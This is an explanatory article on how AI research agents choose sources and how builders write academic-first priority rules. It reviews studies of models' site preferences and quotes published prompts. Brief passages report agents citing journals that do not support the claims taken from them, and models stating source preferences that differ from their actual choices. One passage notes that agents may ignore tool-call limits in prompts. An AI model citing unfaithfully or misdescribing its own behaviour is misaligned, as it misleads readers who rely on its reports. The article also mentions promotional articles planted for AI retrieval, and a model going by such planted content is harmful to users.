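# Source priority in AI research agents: preferring scholarly sources to general web pages

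## How a research agent finds and chooses its sources

A research agent is a language model that searches repeatedly, reads pages, decides what to do next, and writes an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to such systems, says they are converging on the same design: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize.

A research agent's answer can only be as good as the pages it finds, so people who build or use these agents often add a priority rule, an instruction or mechanism that makes the agent search or read some kinds of source before others, or give them more weight. A common version is academic-first retrieval, which puts scholarly databases (searchable indexes of research papers, such as PubMed, arXiv or Semantic Scholar) ahead of general web search. But an agent chooses among sources at several stages, and a rule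 that governs one stage may not affect the others.

### One question, start to finish

OpenAI's developer documentation includes a sample request for a research model to work out the economic impact of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, on global healthcare systems. An agent might begin by splitting this into parts, such as what the drug costs, how many people take it and what it saves in later treatment. In their survey *Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this stage planning and list three stages after it: writing queries, exploring the web and generating the report.

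*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent's searching and reading to three actions: search, fetch and stop. To search, the agent submits a query, such as "semaglutide annual spending health service", and a search engine returns its top results in ranked order. Each result has a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. To fetch, the agent submits one address and gets back the text of that page. The model chooses each action based on the question, its own earlier actions and everything the tools have returned. It might open a journal article, find that the cost figures end in 2023, and search again with a later year in the query. When it chooses to stop, it writes the report from what it has gathered and attaches citations.

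*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined web searches in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the chatbots searched, Claude averaged the fewest queries per prompt, at 1.8, and Grok the most, at 4.6. Each query returned about 5 web addresses on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT. Later queries were more specific and took more of their words from earlier results, so a poor early page can influence later searches. Harder tasks run much longer. One agent that Yu and colleagues tested averaged 42 to 62 steps per task, depending on the benchmark.

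### Five points where source quality can enter

The agent first calls a search tool, and it may have several to choose from. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives its agent one tool for the web and another for scientific papers. Yu and colleagues counted the steps in which an agent running on MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, used the wrong tool for the kind of source it needed, such as looking up an arXiv paper with a Wikipedia search tool. The agent made this mistake in 1,163 of 4,362 steps on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, but in only 72 of 4,666 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find.

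The search engine then ranks the results, which determines the few that the model sees. Engines differ a great deal in what they return. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. Models given the same instruction about sources therefore choose from different results on different platforms.

The agent then chooses which pages to open, and sometimes it opens none. Yu and colleagues recorded reliance on snippets as a failure in 17 of 100 BrowseComp tasks for MiroThinker-30B and in 20 for GPT-5-mini. As is common, the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent may open only addresses that a search has returned, so it cannot open the best paper if the search missed it.

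When pages conflict, the agent has to choose which version to write into its answer as true. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 check for reports that overlooked a conflict or relied too heavily on one source, often one that the agent found early or that appeared prominently. GPT-5 flagged 10 of 100 tasks for one research system and 23 of 100 for another. The counts combine both faults, and the two systems ran on different models, so the results show that the problem occurs but don't measure how often agents mishandle conflicts.

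Last, the agent decides what to cite, which can be a separate step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a dedicated citation agent that goes through the finished report and the collected documents to work out where the citations belong. OpenAI's search tool can return all the web addresses the model consulted, which are often more than it cited. Amani and colleagues broke responses into single claims and checked each against the pages the agent had retrieved. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of all claims were supported by pages that the agent had retrieved but never cited. At least another 15% or so matched no retrieved page and probably came from the model's memory.

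A rule at one of these points does not necessarily affect the others. An agent instructed to cite only journals can take a number from a blog and cite a journal article that does not support it, which is an unfaithful citation. An agent that searches PubMed first can still move on to the web and choose a news article because it is clearer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, instructed most of the models it tested to "prefer reputable institutions, peer-reviewed research, official documentation, and high-quality journalism". The instruction does not specify whether that means searching them first, opening them first, relying on them or citing them.

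Mechanical limits restrict the agent more, but they also have gaps. An allowlist is a fixed list of sites from which the agent may take results. Pages from other sites do not appear in the search results, so the agent has no outside pages to open. However, the list does not help the agent decide which of two permitted sources to believe, and it does not stop the model from writing from memory.

### Why search rank is a poor guide to reliability

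Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the main signals Google uses to order results, including matching keywords, data on how people interact with results, links from other prominent websites, how well a page works on a phone, and the searcher's location. Google treats links from prominent sites as one sign of expertise and trustworthiness, but none of these signals involves checking a page's claims against evidence. Google also ranks mainly page by page, so a high position doesn't show that the publisher is reliable.

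Zhong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts*, give a more exact account of commercial ranking. The team, which includes engineers at the Chinese search company Baidu, writes a page's score for a query as S = Φ(R, A, T, Q). R is relevance, A authority, T freshness and Q quality, and the function Φ weights them differently for different queries. The names promise more than the definitions deliver:

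- Authority comes from a fixed ranking of site types, such as government sites, company sites and verified individuals, and stays the same whatever the question.
- Freshness compares the publication date with how recent an answer the query seems to need.
- Quality means organisation and readability.

A tidy, recent page on an official site can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Zhong and colleagues argue that this matters more when a model does the reading. A person using a search engine can look at a doubtful page and go back to the search results, but the reader of an agent's report mostly sees the answer.

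Publishers also work to raise their pages' search rankings. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the search-optimisation industry at $80 billion and cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results showed certain signs of optimisation. Optimised pages can still be accurate. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes a newer trade aimed at AI systems, in which operators place promotional articles on platforms that these systems already treat as reliable. An article can work without a human reader, as long as the system retrieves it. Anthropic's testers noticed that their early research agents favoured content farms, which produce cheap pages written to rank high in search engines.

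Studies that compare search rank with rated quality give mixed results. In *Assessing the quality of online resources for vascular neurosurgery*, Garber, Kräutler and colleagues (2026) took the first 20 Google results for nine search terms in English and in German. Two raters scored 355 pages on DISCERN, a scale for health information that ran from 16 to 80 in this study. English pages nearer the top scored better, with a rank correlation of −0.315 (−1 would mean that quality fell with every step down the list). Their median score was 49.8 in the first five places and between 40 and 42 further down. The researchers found no significant link between rank and quality for the German pages.

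*Assessing the quality of internet resources on pediatric neurosurgery for caregivers* reports a weak link between page quality and search rank on Google in both languages (−0.243 overall). *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link for type 2 diabetes pages on Google or Yahoo. On Bing, lower-quality pages tended to rank higher, but this was the only significant result in nine tests (p = 0.04), so it may be due to chance.

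Rank seems to carry some information, at least at the very top of English-language results. But DISCERN rates how well a page informs patients and does not test its clinical accuracy, so even the favourable correlations do not show that higher-ranked pages are more often right.

### Kinds of source, and who has checked them

Priority rules usually name kinds of source. The kinds differ in how much checking a page has had before an agent finds it.

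| Kind | What it is | Usual checking before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | A research report in a journal or conference proceedings | A few specialists read the manuscript and an editor decides. They seldom repeat the work. |
| Preprint | A paper made public before peer review, or without it | The hosting site may screen for scope and obvious problems. Nobody referees the findings. |
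| Review article | A paper that summarises earlier studies, sometimes by a systematic method | Usually peer review of the summary. The referees do not recheck every study in it. |
| Official document | A law, drug label, guideline or set of statistics from a public body | The issuing body's own staff, sometimes with outside experts or a public consultation |
| News report | A journalist's account of recent events | An editor, often against a deadline. Some outlets employ fact-checkers. |
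| Forum post | A message from a user on a site such as Reddit | Usually none. Other users may object afterwards. |
| Content-farm page | A cheap page written to rank high in search engines | Little or none for accuracy |

How thoroughly a document has been checked doesn't determine whether it is the right source for a claim. A drug label isn't peer reviewed, but it is the right source for what a regulator approved because it is a primary source, the document where a finding, record or decision was first set down. A review article that describes the label is a secondary source, even if it appears in a good journal.

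arXiv consists largely of preprints, and Semantic Scholar indexes preprints alongside journal papers. A rule that puts academic sources first therefore does not necessarily favour peer-reviewed work.

### Four properties that "quality" runs together

An instruction to use high-quality sources can refer to any of four properties. One is the publisher's reliability, meaning its record of getting things right, which depends on the subject. Zhong and colleagues give the example of someone asking how often to take ibuprofen. A physician's page may be as good as one from Beijing's health commission, even though a ranking by type of site would put the physician's page lower.

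Another is closeness to the original evidence, meaning how many retellings separate the page from the primary source. Freshness is whether the information still holds when the question is asked. A publication date can be misleading here because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, a new article may repeat an outdated policy, while an old document may still state the current one. Relevance is whether the page contains something that helps answer the question.

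Suppose a user asks what one country's health service spent on semaglutide last year, and the search returns four pages. A review article in a respected medical journal has the most reliable publisher, but its cost data end three years ago. The manufacturer's annual report is closest to the original evidence, since the company recorded the sales itself, but it breaks them down only by continent. This morning's news story about a price cut is the most recent. A consultant's blog post is the only page with the figure the user wants, but it gives no source.

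The instruction "use high-quality sources" does not settle whether an agent should use the review article, the annual report or the blog post. An agent that puts academic sources first chooses the review article and gives an out-of-date answer. If it prefers primary sources instead, it chooses the annual report and has to estimate one country's share. A careful researcher would probably treat the blog post as a lead and look for the health service's own accounts.

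In real search results, too, a source can score well on one of these properties and poorly on another. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score 3,996 sources from 12 AI and search systems on eight measures, after calibrating it on 45 pages that people had graded. Google's top five results were about as relevant as the pages GPT-5 cited (3.95 against 3.92 out of 5) but less accurate (4.22 against 4.77). Scores for a page's owner, author and domain tended to rise and fall together. Freshness had almost no correlation with any other measure, so selecting sources only by the publisher's standing does little to ensure that the information is current.

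## Measuring which sources an agent prefers without a rule

It helps to know which sources the agent already favours before adding a priority rule. If it already picks papers over blog posts, the rule will change little. Without a record of which sources the agent chose before the rule, nobody can tell what the rule changed.

A source preference is a model's tendency to favour some sources over others when the content is equally good, so measuring it means holding the content constant. Counting citations is not enough, because an agent may cite arXiv more often than Medium, a blogging platform, only because arXiv had more relevant pages or ranked higher in the search results. To control for content, some researchers match equally good search results, while others put different labels on the same text. A looser approach is to score the pages that agents cite.

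### Matching equally good search results

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for research papers. For each request, the agent wrote a query and received up to ten results from Tavily, a commercial search service. It saw each result's title, snippet and web address, and selected as many results as it thought worth showing the user. It could not open pages, so the experiment covers only how agents choose from search results.

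To find equally good results, the team split each request into requirements. For example, a request for work that compresses the language model BERT with a "ternary network" requires model compression, BERT and a ternary network. A separate language model then checked each result's title and snippet against each requirement, without seeing the site's name or address. On a sample of 100 scholarly results, it agreed with human annotators 85% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Two results from different sites formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements.

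A result's position in the list also affects whether a model picks it, so the team showed the agent each list several times, moving every result along by one place until each had appeared in every position. A list of ten results takes ten runs. The researchers could then compare two results at the same position, for example by checking whether the agent picked A when A was third and whether it picked B when B was third. They scored the comparison +1 if the agent picked only A, −1 if it picked only B, and 0 if it picked both or neither.

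Averaging these scores for each site would penalise sites that happened to meet strong competitors. The team instead fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors who have not all faced the same opponents. It gives each site a rating, β, and finds the set of ratings that best explains all the comparisons together. For two sites i and j, the chances of the three outcomes are proportional to these quantities:

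- The agent picks only the result from i: e^β_i
- The agent picks only the result from j: e^β_j
- A tie: ν · e^((β_i + β_j)/2), where ν sets how common ties are

The average site has a rating of 0. A site's preference score, τ, is the expected result of a comparison with that average site:

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν · e^(β/2))

Suppose a site has a rating of 1 and ν is 2, so two equally rated sites tie half the time. Then τ = (2.718 − 1) / (2.718 + 1 + 3.297) = 0.245. The agent would pick this site's results about 24 percentage points more often than equally good results from the average site.

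The team called a site preferred or avoided only if its rating differed from zero by more than chance would explain. They called every other site neutral, which can just mean that there was too little data.

### How models scored scholarly sites

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others, whether the search was for products, hotels or papers. This table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models, in percentage points, for ten sites that often came up in searches for papers.

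| Site | What it mainly hosts | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Conference and journal papers on language technology | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv | Preprints | +16 | +34 |
| NeurIPS | Papers from a machine-learning conference | +13 | +34 |
| MDPI | Open-access journals | +7 | +24 |
| NIH | US government health research, including PubMed | +2 | +21 |
| OpenReview | Conference submissions and their reviews | +1 | +29 |
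| ScienceDirect | Journals from the publisher Elsevier | −1 | +18 |
| Emergent Mind | Summaries of papers | −22 | +13 |
| Medium | Blog posts | −26 | −5 |
| Reddit | Forum posts | −38 | −21 |

Even without a rule, these models tend to prefer academic sites when a user asks for papers. Of the 20 sites that came up most often, most models preferred 14 and avoided three: Medium, Reddit and YouTube. The results are weaker evidence about questions that don't mention papers, such as what a drug costs a health service.

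Every model scored arXiv, which hosts preprints, above ScienceDirect, which hosts journal articles, so the ranking does not follow peer review. This may be because the sample requests in Song and colleagues' paper are all about machine learning, where researchers routinely post their work on arXiv. Models might rank the two sites differently for medicine.

Some of the gap between arXiv and Medium may also reflect good judgement. The team left "is a paper" out of the requirements, reasoning that every correct answer would be one. A blog post about a method could therefore form a matched pair with a paper about it, even though the user had asked for papers. An agent that chose the paper would be following the request, but that choice would count as a source preference.

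The models had similar preferences for most sites but differed on Emergent Mind. Six preferred it, while both GPT models and Gemini 3.7 Flash avoided it. A builder can't assume that a preference measured on one model will hold for another, especially for sites that repackage papers.

### When the preferred site has the worse result

A preference between two equally good results does little harm, so the team also paired results in which one met exactly one requirement fewer than the other. They looked at the comparisons in which the agent picked only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent picked the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and types of request). It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

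In the searches for papers, the 12 models picked the worse result from the preferred site in 48% to 70% of these comparisons, and the worse result from the avoided site in 1% to 9%.

These figures probably overstate the harm. An agent that passes over a closely matching Reddit thread for a paper that matches slightly less well may be doing what the user wants. Similarly, in shopping, the six common sites that most models avoided (YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram) are not mainly shops. A user may prefer a product page that misses a requirement to a video that meets it.

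### Hiding and swapping the site's name

To find out how much a site's name matters, Song and colleagues replayed the saved searches of 11 models with the web addresses removed and site names replaced by "the website". When they put this information back, the scores of preferred sites rose by 5.8 points on average and those of avoided sites fell by 5.9. For nine of the models, more than 80% of the change came from the web address alone.

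Hiding the names weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so models must also be responding to something else that differs between sites, perhaps snippet style or signs that a page is a paper.

In a stricter test, the team paired a result from a preferred site with a matched result from an avoided site and had the agent choose one. Each result appeared under both web addresses and in both positions, so any remaining difference had to come from the address. In searches for papers, models chose a result 8.8 to 21.4 percentage points more often when it carried the preferred address. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, choosing the preferred address 61% of the time and the avoided one 39%. The effect was larger in product searches, at 19.2 to 64.7 points.

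The address alone therefore changes what an agent picks, though for papers the effect is much smaller than one might expect from the 68% figure. Teams can run this test on their own agents using saved search results and only four model calls per pair.

### Where the preference may come from

A site's name can be a useful clue to whether a result meets the user's requirements. Among the 20 most frequent scholarly sites for each model, those with higher preference scores also tended to meet more of these requirements (a correlation of 0.68). A model that saw the same pattern in training might learn to rely on the name instead of checking the result.

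Song and colleagues showed that training can make a model prefer one source over another. They taught three small models to choose between products from invented shops, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In one version, a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products met the same requirements. When the shop had the better product in half of the training pairs, the models chose it about half the time. Balanced training also reduced the models' existing preference for Amazon over rival shops. They had chosen Amazon 54% to 63% of the time, and this fell to about 50%.

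The experiment shows that preferences can arise this way, but it does not show that commercial models acquired theirs this way, because the team had no access to those models' training data.

Models also seem to rely on a source's reputation when a snippet lacks relevant information. One request was for a children's shirt under $50, and neither result gave a price. The agent chose the shirt from Walmart over the one from eBay, citing "typical Walmart pricing".

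The team tried three ways to counter this in five models. At first, the models chose the preferred shop's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same suitable price to both products lowered that rate by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Telling the model that the web address had nothing to do with the price changed the rate by at most 1.3 points. Telling it that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the rate by 7.4 to 22.5 points. It seems easier to give a model a new assumption than to remove an old one, but the new assumption has to be true. The team ran this test only on products, so nobody knows whether models fill gaps in a paper's snippet the same way.

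### The same text under different names

Results matched on a list of requirements can still differ in ways the list leaves out. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, avoided this problem by giving models two texts with the same meaning and changing only the names attached to them.

For research papers, they took recent preprints and had ChatGPT paraphrase each title and abstract twice. Using two paraphrases, and not the original and one paraphrase, kept the models from simply favouring machine-written text. The researchers labelled each version with a different journal or conference and had the model recommend one. The labels came from 50 publications, ten from each of five fields. Each publication met every other equally often, so the team did not need a Bradley-Terry model and could use a simple percentage:

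preference percentage = times the model chose the publication ÷ comparisons involving that publication

The models' preferences depended heavily on the paper's topic. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% for computer vision papers. They also favoured ACL, a language-technology conference, over CVPR, a computer-vision conference, for papers about language, and CVPR over ACL for papers about vision.

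This is mostly what a careful reader would want. A single ranking of journals could not reproduce it, and a rule that put *NEJM* first for every question would be worse than no rule. But some of the models' rankings were odd. The models ranked *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour* highly in every field, and for papers on language they put *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation. Builders therefore need to test an agent on the subjects it will work on.

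Khan and colleagues asked models which sources they prefer and compared the answers with the models' actual choices. Agreement varied widely between models and between kinds of source, and the stated preferences were more extreme than the actual ones. Asking a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices, although it is simpler.

The way a source is named or described also affects a model's preference. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle. When the researchers replaced names with credentials, models consistently favoured publications with a higher h5-index, which is based on how often other papers cite a publication's articles from the past five years. They were less consistent about age, often treating "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of "years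 old". A test should therefore show sources in the form the agent will see in use, which for most search tools includes a web address.

Telling models not to favour any news source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for articles from the left and centre. The team tested this on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects articles from the political left, centre and right. Instructions that named something to look for worked better. When told to put price first, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. This fits the results on missing prices, but neither team tried using instructions to remove a model's preference among academic sources.

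The models in this study were small or are now old: GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, from April 2025, and ten open-weight models with 1.2 to 14.7 billion parameters. The larger models had stronger preferences. Song and colleagues tested more recent models, though many were the smaller, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones. Within the Qwen and Llama families, they found stronger preferences in newer models than in older ones. Neither study tested today's largest models, whose preferences may be stronger still.

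### Scoring the pages that agents cite

In both of these studies, the agent chooses between short texts and never opens a page. *SourceBench*, a comparison of 12 AI and search systems by Jin and colleagues, instead evaluates the pages that appear in finished answers. This table lists its eight measures, each scored from 1 to 5, and the average difference between the automatic grader's scores and the human graders' scores.

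| Measure | What earns a 5 | Grader's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The page answers the question in full | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | It supports its claims with primary sources | 0.37 |
| Neutrality | It is balanced and unemotional | 0.50 |
| Freshness | It is up to date, usually with a change in the past year | 0.91 |
| Ownership | It says who runs the site and how to reach them | 0.54 |
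| Author | It names an author with credentials that a reader can check | 0.44 |
| Domain | The site belongs to an established institution or brand | 0.41 |
| Layout | It is easy to read, without intrusive advertising | 0.46 |

The team gave extra weight to relevance, accuracy and neutrality and converted the results to a scale of up to 100. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and the search tool Gensee with 81.8. Google's top five results came seventh with 79.9, and Tavily came last with 78.3. All the systems except GPT-5 scored within about five points of each other.

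Such small gaps may not mean much. One of the five authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, the company behind the tool that ranked third. The automatic grader was least accurate on freshness, where its score differed from the human score by almost a point on average. Its worked examples came from the same 45 human-graded pages that the team used to measure its errors, so it could do worse on new pages.

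The scoring rules are a bigger problem for anyone testing academic-first retrieval. Any government or university address gets a 5 for its domain, so a rule that steers an agent towards such sites will raise the agent's score even if its answers don't improve. A 2012 page edited in 2025 can get full marks for freshness, even if the edit was unrelated to the claim the agent took from it. The accuracy score depends partly on whether a page cites good sources, which is not the same as checking what the page says.

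The 100 questions came from collections of shopping requests, multi-step factual questions, claims to check, debates and Quora posts, and none was a literature search. The scores also depend on both the model's choices and the results its search tool returned, so a low score could mean that the agent chose badly or that it had no better sources to choose from. A smaller experiment with DeepSeek models and two search tools suggests that the search tool matters a good deal.

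### Why popularity and media ratings are poor substitutes

Other researchers use existing ratings of whole websites, which lets them audit far more citations. A common choice is Tranco, which ranks sites by popularity. Amani and colleagues compared the Tranco ranks of the pages that chatbots cited with those of all the pages the chatbots retrieved. The cited pages tended to come from more popular sites, which the team calls "more authoritative".

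Comparing what an agent cited with what it could have cited is a good idea, because agents leave out most of what they find. In the donated conversations, DeepSeek cited 34% of the pages it retrieved, Claude 20%, ChatGPT 13% and Grok 2%. But the team did not match the pages for relevance or position, so popular sites may have been cited because they had better answers or ranked higher.

For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines, Google and Bing. The median site that ChatGPT cited ranked 713th in the Tranco popularity ranking, close to Google's 746th. The other five AI engines cited less popular sites than Google, with medians from 1,362nd for Perplexity to 3,912th for Copilot. These results are compatible with the other study's, though they seem opposite, because an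 agent can pick the more popular sites from its own search results and still cite less popular sites than Google shows on its first page.

Neither result is strong evidence of quality. Tranco ranks sites by estimated traffic, so a specialist journal with a few thousand readers will rank far below a celebrity news site. Tranco also ranked only 45% to 57% of the sites in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, depending on the search engine.

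The same audit used credibility scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers rate news outlets on their factual record and political leaning. These ratings covered only 9% to 29% of the sites. Wikipedia scored −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10 and made up 32% of rated citations, so an engine's average depended heavily on how often it cited Wikipedia. Gemini cited it most and had the lowest credibility scores. Bing had the highest, partly because 9% of its rated results came from Cambridge University Press's website, which scored 8.3.

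That website hosts a popular dictionary as well as academic journals, and a rating of the whole site gives both the same score. arXiv has the same problem on a larger scale, since careful studies and very poor ones share one domain. Ratings of news outlets are not meant to judge whether a study had enough participants or whether its conclusions follow from its data. The queries were also a poor match, since most were based on trending topics on Google and X, and the largest category was arts and entertainment.

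For academic-first retrieval, a more useful baseline is to log every result the agent saw, opened and cited, and to label each by kind, such as journal article, preprint, official document or blog post. If papers make up 20% of the search results and 60% of the citations, either the agent already favours papers or the papers were better results. Swapping the web addresses between results can help to distinguish these explanations. If papers rarely appear in the results at all, the agent's preferences are not the main problem. These measurements don't show which version of a claim an agent adopts when sources disagree, or whether a claim repeated on several weak pages can outweigh one good paper.

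## Writing the priority rule into the agent's instructions

The simplest way to change which sources an agent uses is to give it written guidance. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that human testers had noticed its early research agents consistently choosing content farms over better pages that ranked lower in the search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Its engineers added advice on source quality to the agents' prompts, which they said helped fix the problem. They published no figures, so it is hard to know how much the advice helped or which part of it mattered.

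Some of the pages the agents should have chosen were personal blogs. A rule that put scholarly databases first would have led the agents to the PDFs but not to the blogs. The case therefore supports giving agents some guidance about sources, but not academic-first retrieval in particular.

### What Anthropic told its agents

In Anthropic's system, a lead agent splits up the question and hands the parts to subagents, which search and read. Anthropic published example prompts for both. *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, an independent summary of those files, lists the warning signs that a subagent should look for on a page:

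- Speculation, including words such as "could" and "may", and financial projections
- A news aggregator where the original report should be
- False authority
- Passive sentences that hide who said something
- Marketing language
- Cherry-picked data

A subagent that spots one of these signs reports the concern to the lead agent along with the facts it found. It does not have to discard the page.

Most of the signs concern how a page is written, so an agent can apply them to a site it has never seen, and a good personal blog will pass. But they suit journalism better than science. Careful papers often use "may", and their methods sections are full of passive sentences, so an agent that applied the list mechanically would distrust good research. A clearly written page with a wrong number would show none of the signs.

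The one strict priority rule in the same prompt is that subagents must use relevant private sources the user has connected, such as Google Drive or Slack, before searching the web. For judging public pages, Anthropic preferred "good heuristics rather than rigid rules".

The lead agent also has to include source-quality guidelines in every task it hands out. A priority rule that appears only in a lead agent's prompt may never reach the agents that choose the pages.

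### Tiers, question types and quotas

Other builders rank kinds of source in a strict order. skills.cat's *claude skill cited research*, a published file of instructions for Claude, sorts sources into four tiers and has the agent prefer the higher tier when sources conflict. *research-source-evaluation* is a similar file, but its examples come from software. Their top three tiers have little in common:

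| Tier | skills.cat | *research-source-evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer-reviewed papers, government and institutional reports | Official documentation, technical standards, source code |
| 2 | Manufacturers' specifications, established reference sites, university publications | Official blogs, release notes, posts by a project's core team |
| 3 | Industry blogs, conference talks, well-known practitioners | Reputable technology companies, well-known authors |

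An agent can follow either list easily, and a developer can check the logs to see whether it did. But each list suits the questions its author had in mind. The software list leaves papers out of its top three tiers. The general list puts personal blogs in its bottom tier with forums and social media, although Anthropic's testers counted some personal blogs among the better sources.

A rule can instead depend on the type of question. OpenAI (2025) provides a sample prompt that expands a user's request before the research begins. It includes instructions to link to the original paper rather than a survey or summary for scientific questions, and to prefer official sites to aggregators and "SEO-heavy blogs" for products and travel. Weiss (2026), in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed*, similarly advises librarians to favour clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed evidence for medicine,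 legislation and judgments for law, and company filings and official registers for business.

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea within medicine. A model first identifies what the user wants, then writes three to five queries for suitable sites. It can choose from guidelines, drug references, patient information and PubMed, so a user who asks about a dose need not receive a list of clinical trials.

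These rules fail when the agent puts a question in the wrong category or when the category is too broad. OpenAI's preference for original papers makes sense if the user wants to know who invented a method. But if the user asks whether a treatment works, a systematic review that combines twenty trials is usually a better guide than any one of them, and the agent would favour a single trial under OpenAI's rule.

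Some builders set a quota of sources. Kilo, which makes AI coding tools, asks for at least three primary sources and two community threads in its recipe for a research agent. Software can check a quota by counting, but an agent can meet one with pages it does not need. Three papers may report the same trial, and a question about what a law says may have only one primary source.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their prompts without test results for the advice on sources, so choosing among these forms is largely a matter of judgement. Basing the rule on question types seems best for a general agent, because the right source varies so much by subject. Warning signs can then help the agent choose between pages of the same kind.

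### Published prompts that favour scholarly sources

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, has one of the clearest academic-first prompts. The agent searches PubMed and Europe PMC, another database of biomedical papers, and prefers systematic reviews and randomised trials. It must read an abstract before relying on a paper, and it may cite only records retrieved in that session. If the evidence is insufficient, it has to say so. The prompt restricts the agent to evidence from its tools, which don't include general web search.

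*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, includes two prompts. One, used to generate example research sessions for training, specifies "authoritative sources", names peer-reviewed papers first, and recommends a tool that finds passages in scientific papers. The other, used for the finished agent, lists Google search first and the paper search third, and sets no order of preference among sources. Any preference the finished agent has for papers must therefore come from its training or from the question.

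OpenAI's sample request about semaglutide also names peer-reviewed research first, followed by health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. In the basic version of that example, the only search tool is a general web search, so the instruction can affect which results the agent opens and cites, but it cannot make the agent start in a scholarly database.

### A complete rule

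A rule for a general research agent could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Before you search, decide what kind of document would settle the question. For a research finding, search PubMed or Semantic Scholar first. For a law, an official decision, a company's accounts or the behaviour of a product, go first to the organisation responsible for it. For a recent event, search the news first, then look for the record or statement behind the reports.
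2. Open every source before you rely on it.
3. If two differently worded searches find nothing that answers the question, or only material that is too old, move on. Try official bodies, then established news outlets and named specialists writing about their own field, then the rest of the web. Use anonymous posts only as leads.
4. Stop when you have read a suitable source for each part of the question and one further search has not changed the answer. Stop after 15 tool calls in any case.
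5. When sources disagree, check whether they describe the same people, period or version. Trace each claim to its origin, and count all the pages that repeat one origin as a single source. Prefer the origin that is closest to the evidence and still current. If that does not settle the matter, report both versions.
6. Cite the page where you read each claim. Mark any claim that rests on a preprint, an abstract or a source from further down the list. Name the databases where you searched and found nothing.

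The opening clause names databases and kinds of document because a word like "authoritative" leaves the agent to guess. Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that models respond better to being told what to look for than to being told not to favour certain sources. The agent also needs the right tools. Anthropic told its agents to look through all available tools first and prefer specialised ones, and warned that a bad tool description can send an agent "down completely wrong paths".

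The requirement to open sources is meant to keep the agent from relying on snippets. The same requirement appears in skills.sh's *Verified Research*, a set of instructions for coding agents. For many papers the agent will be able to open only the abstract, so the last clause requires it to disclose when that is the case.

An academic-first rule especially needs a clause about when to move on to other sources, because many questions have no paper that answers them. Anthropic's early agents sometimes searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Two failed searches is a reasonable limit to start with, but a builder should adjust the number after reading logs. The clause lists named specialists alongside news outlets so that the agent can still use the kind of blog Anthropic's testers valued.

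Some systems refuse to answer instead of turning to other sources. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers from a single diabetes guideline. It checks the formal recommendations first, then the tables of criteria, then the supporting text. If the relevant section does not contain enough evidence, it declines to answer. This suits doctors, who may prefer no answer to a poorly supported one, but a general research agent that did the same would refuse many questions that an official website could answer.

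The limit of 15 tool calls matches the budget in *EvidenceAgentBench*. Anthropic's subagents get fewer than five calls for a simple task and up to 15 for a very difficult one, and the system shuts them down if they pass 20. An agent may ignore a limit in its prompt, so it's safer to enforce it in software as well. OpenAI's research models have a `max_tool_calls` setting for this.

Disclosure matters most when the agent finds nothing. Weiss points out that "I found no evidence" may only mean that the tool did not search the right database, language or archive. A reader who knows that the agent searched PubMed but no legal database can judge how much that result means. 21st.dev's *Deep researcher*, a template for a Claude research agent, ends every report with a "confidence & gaps" section, which covers topics where the agent found little and disagreements between sources.

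### Three questions where the order changes

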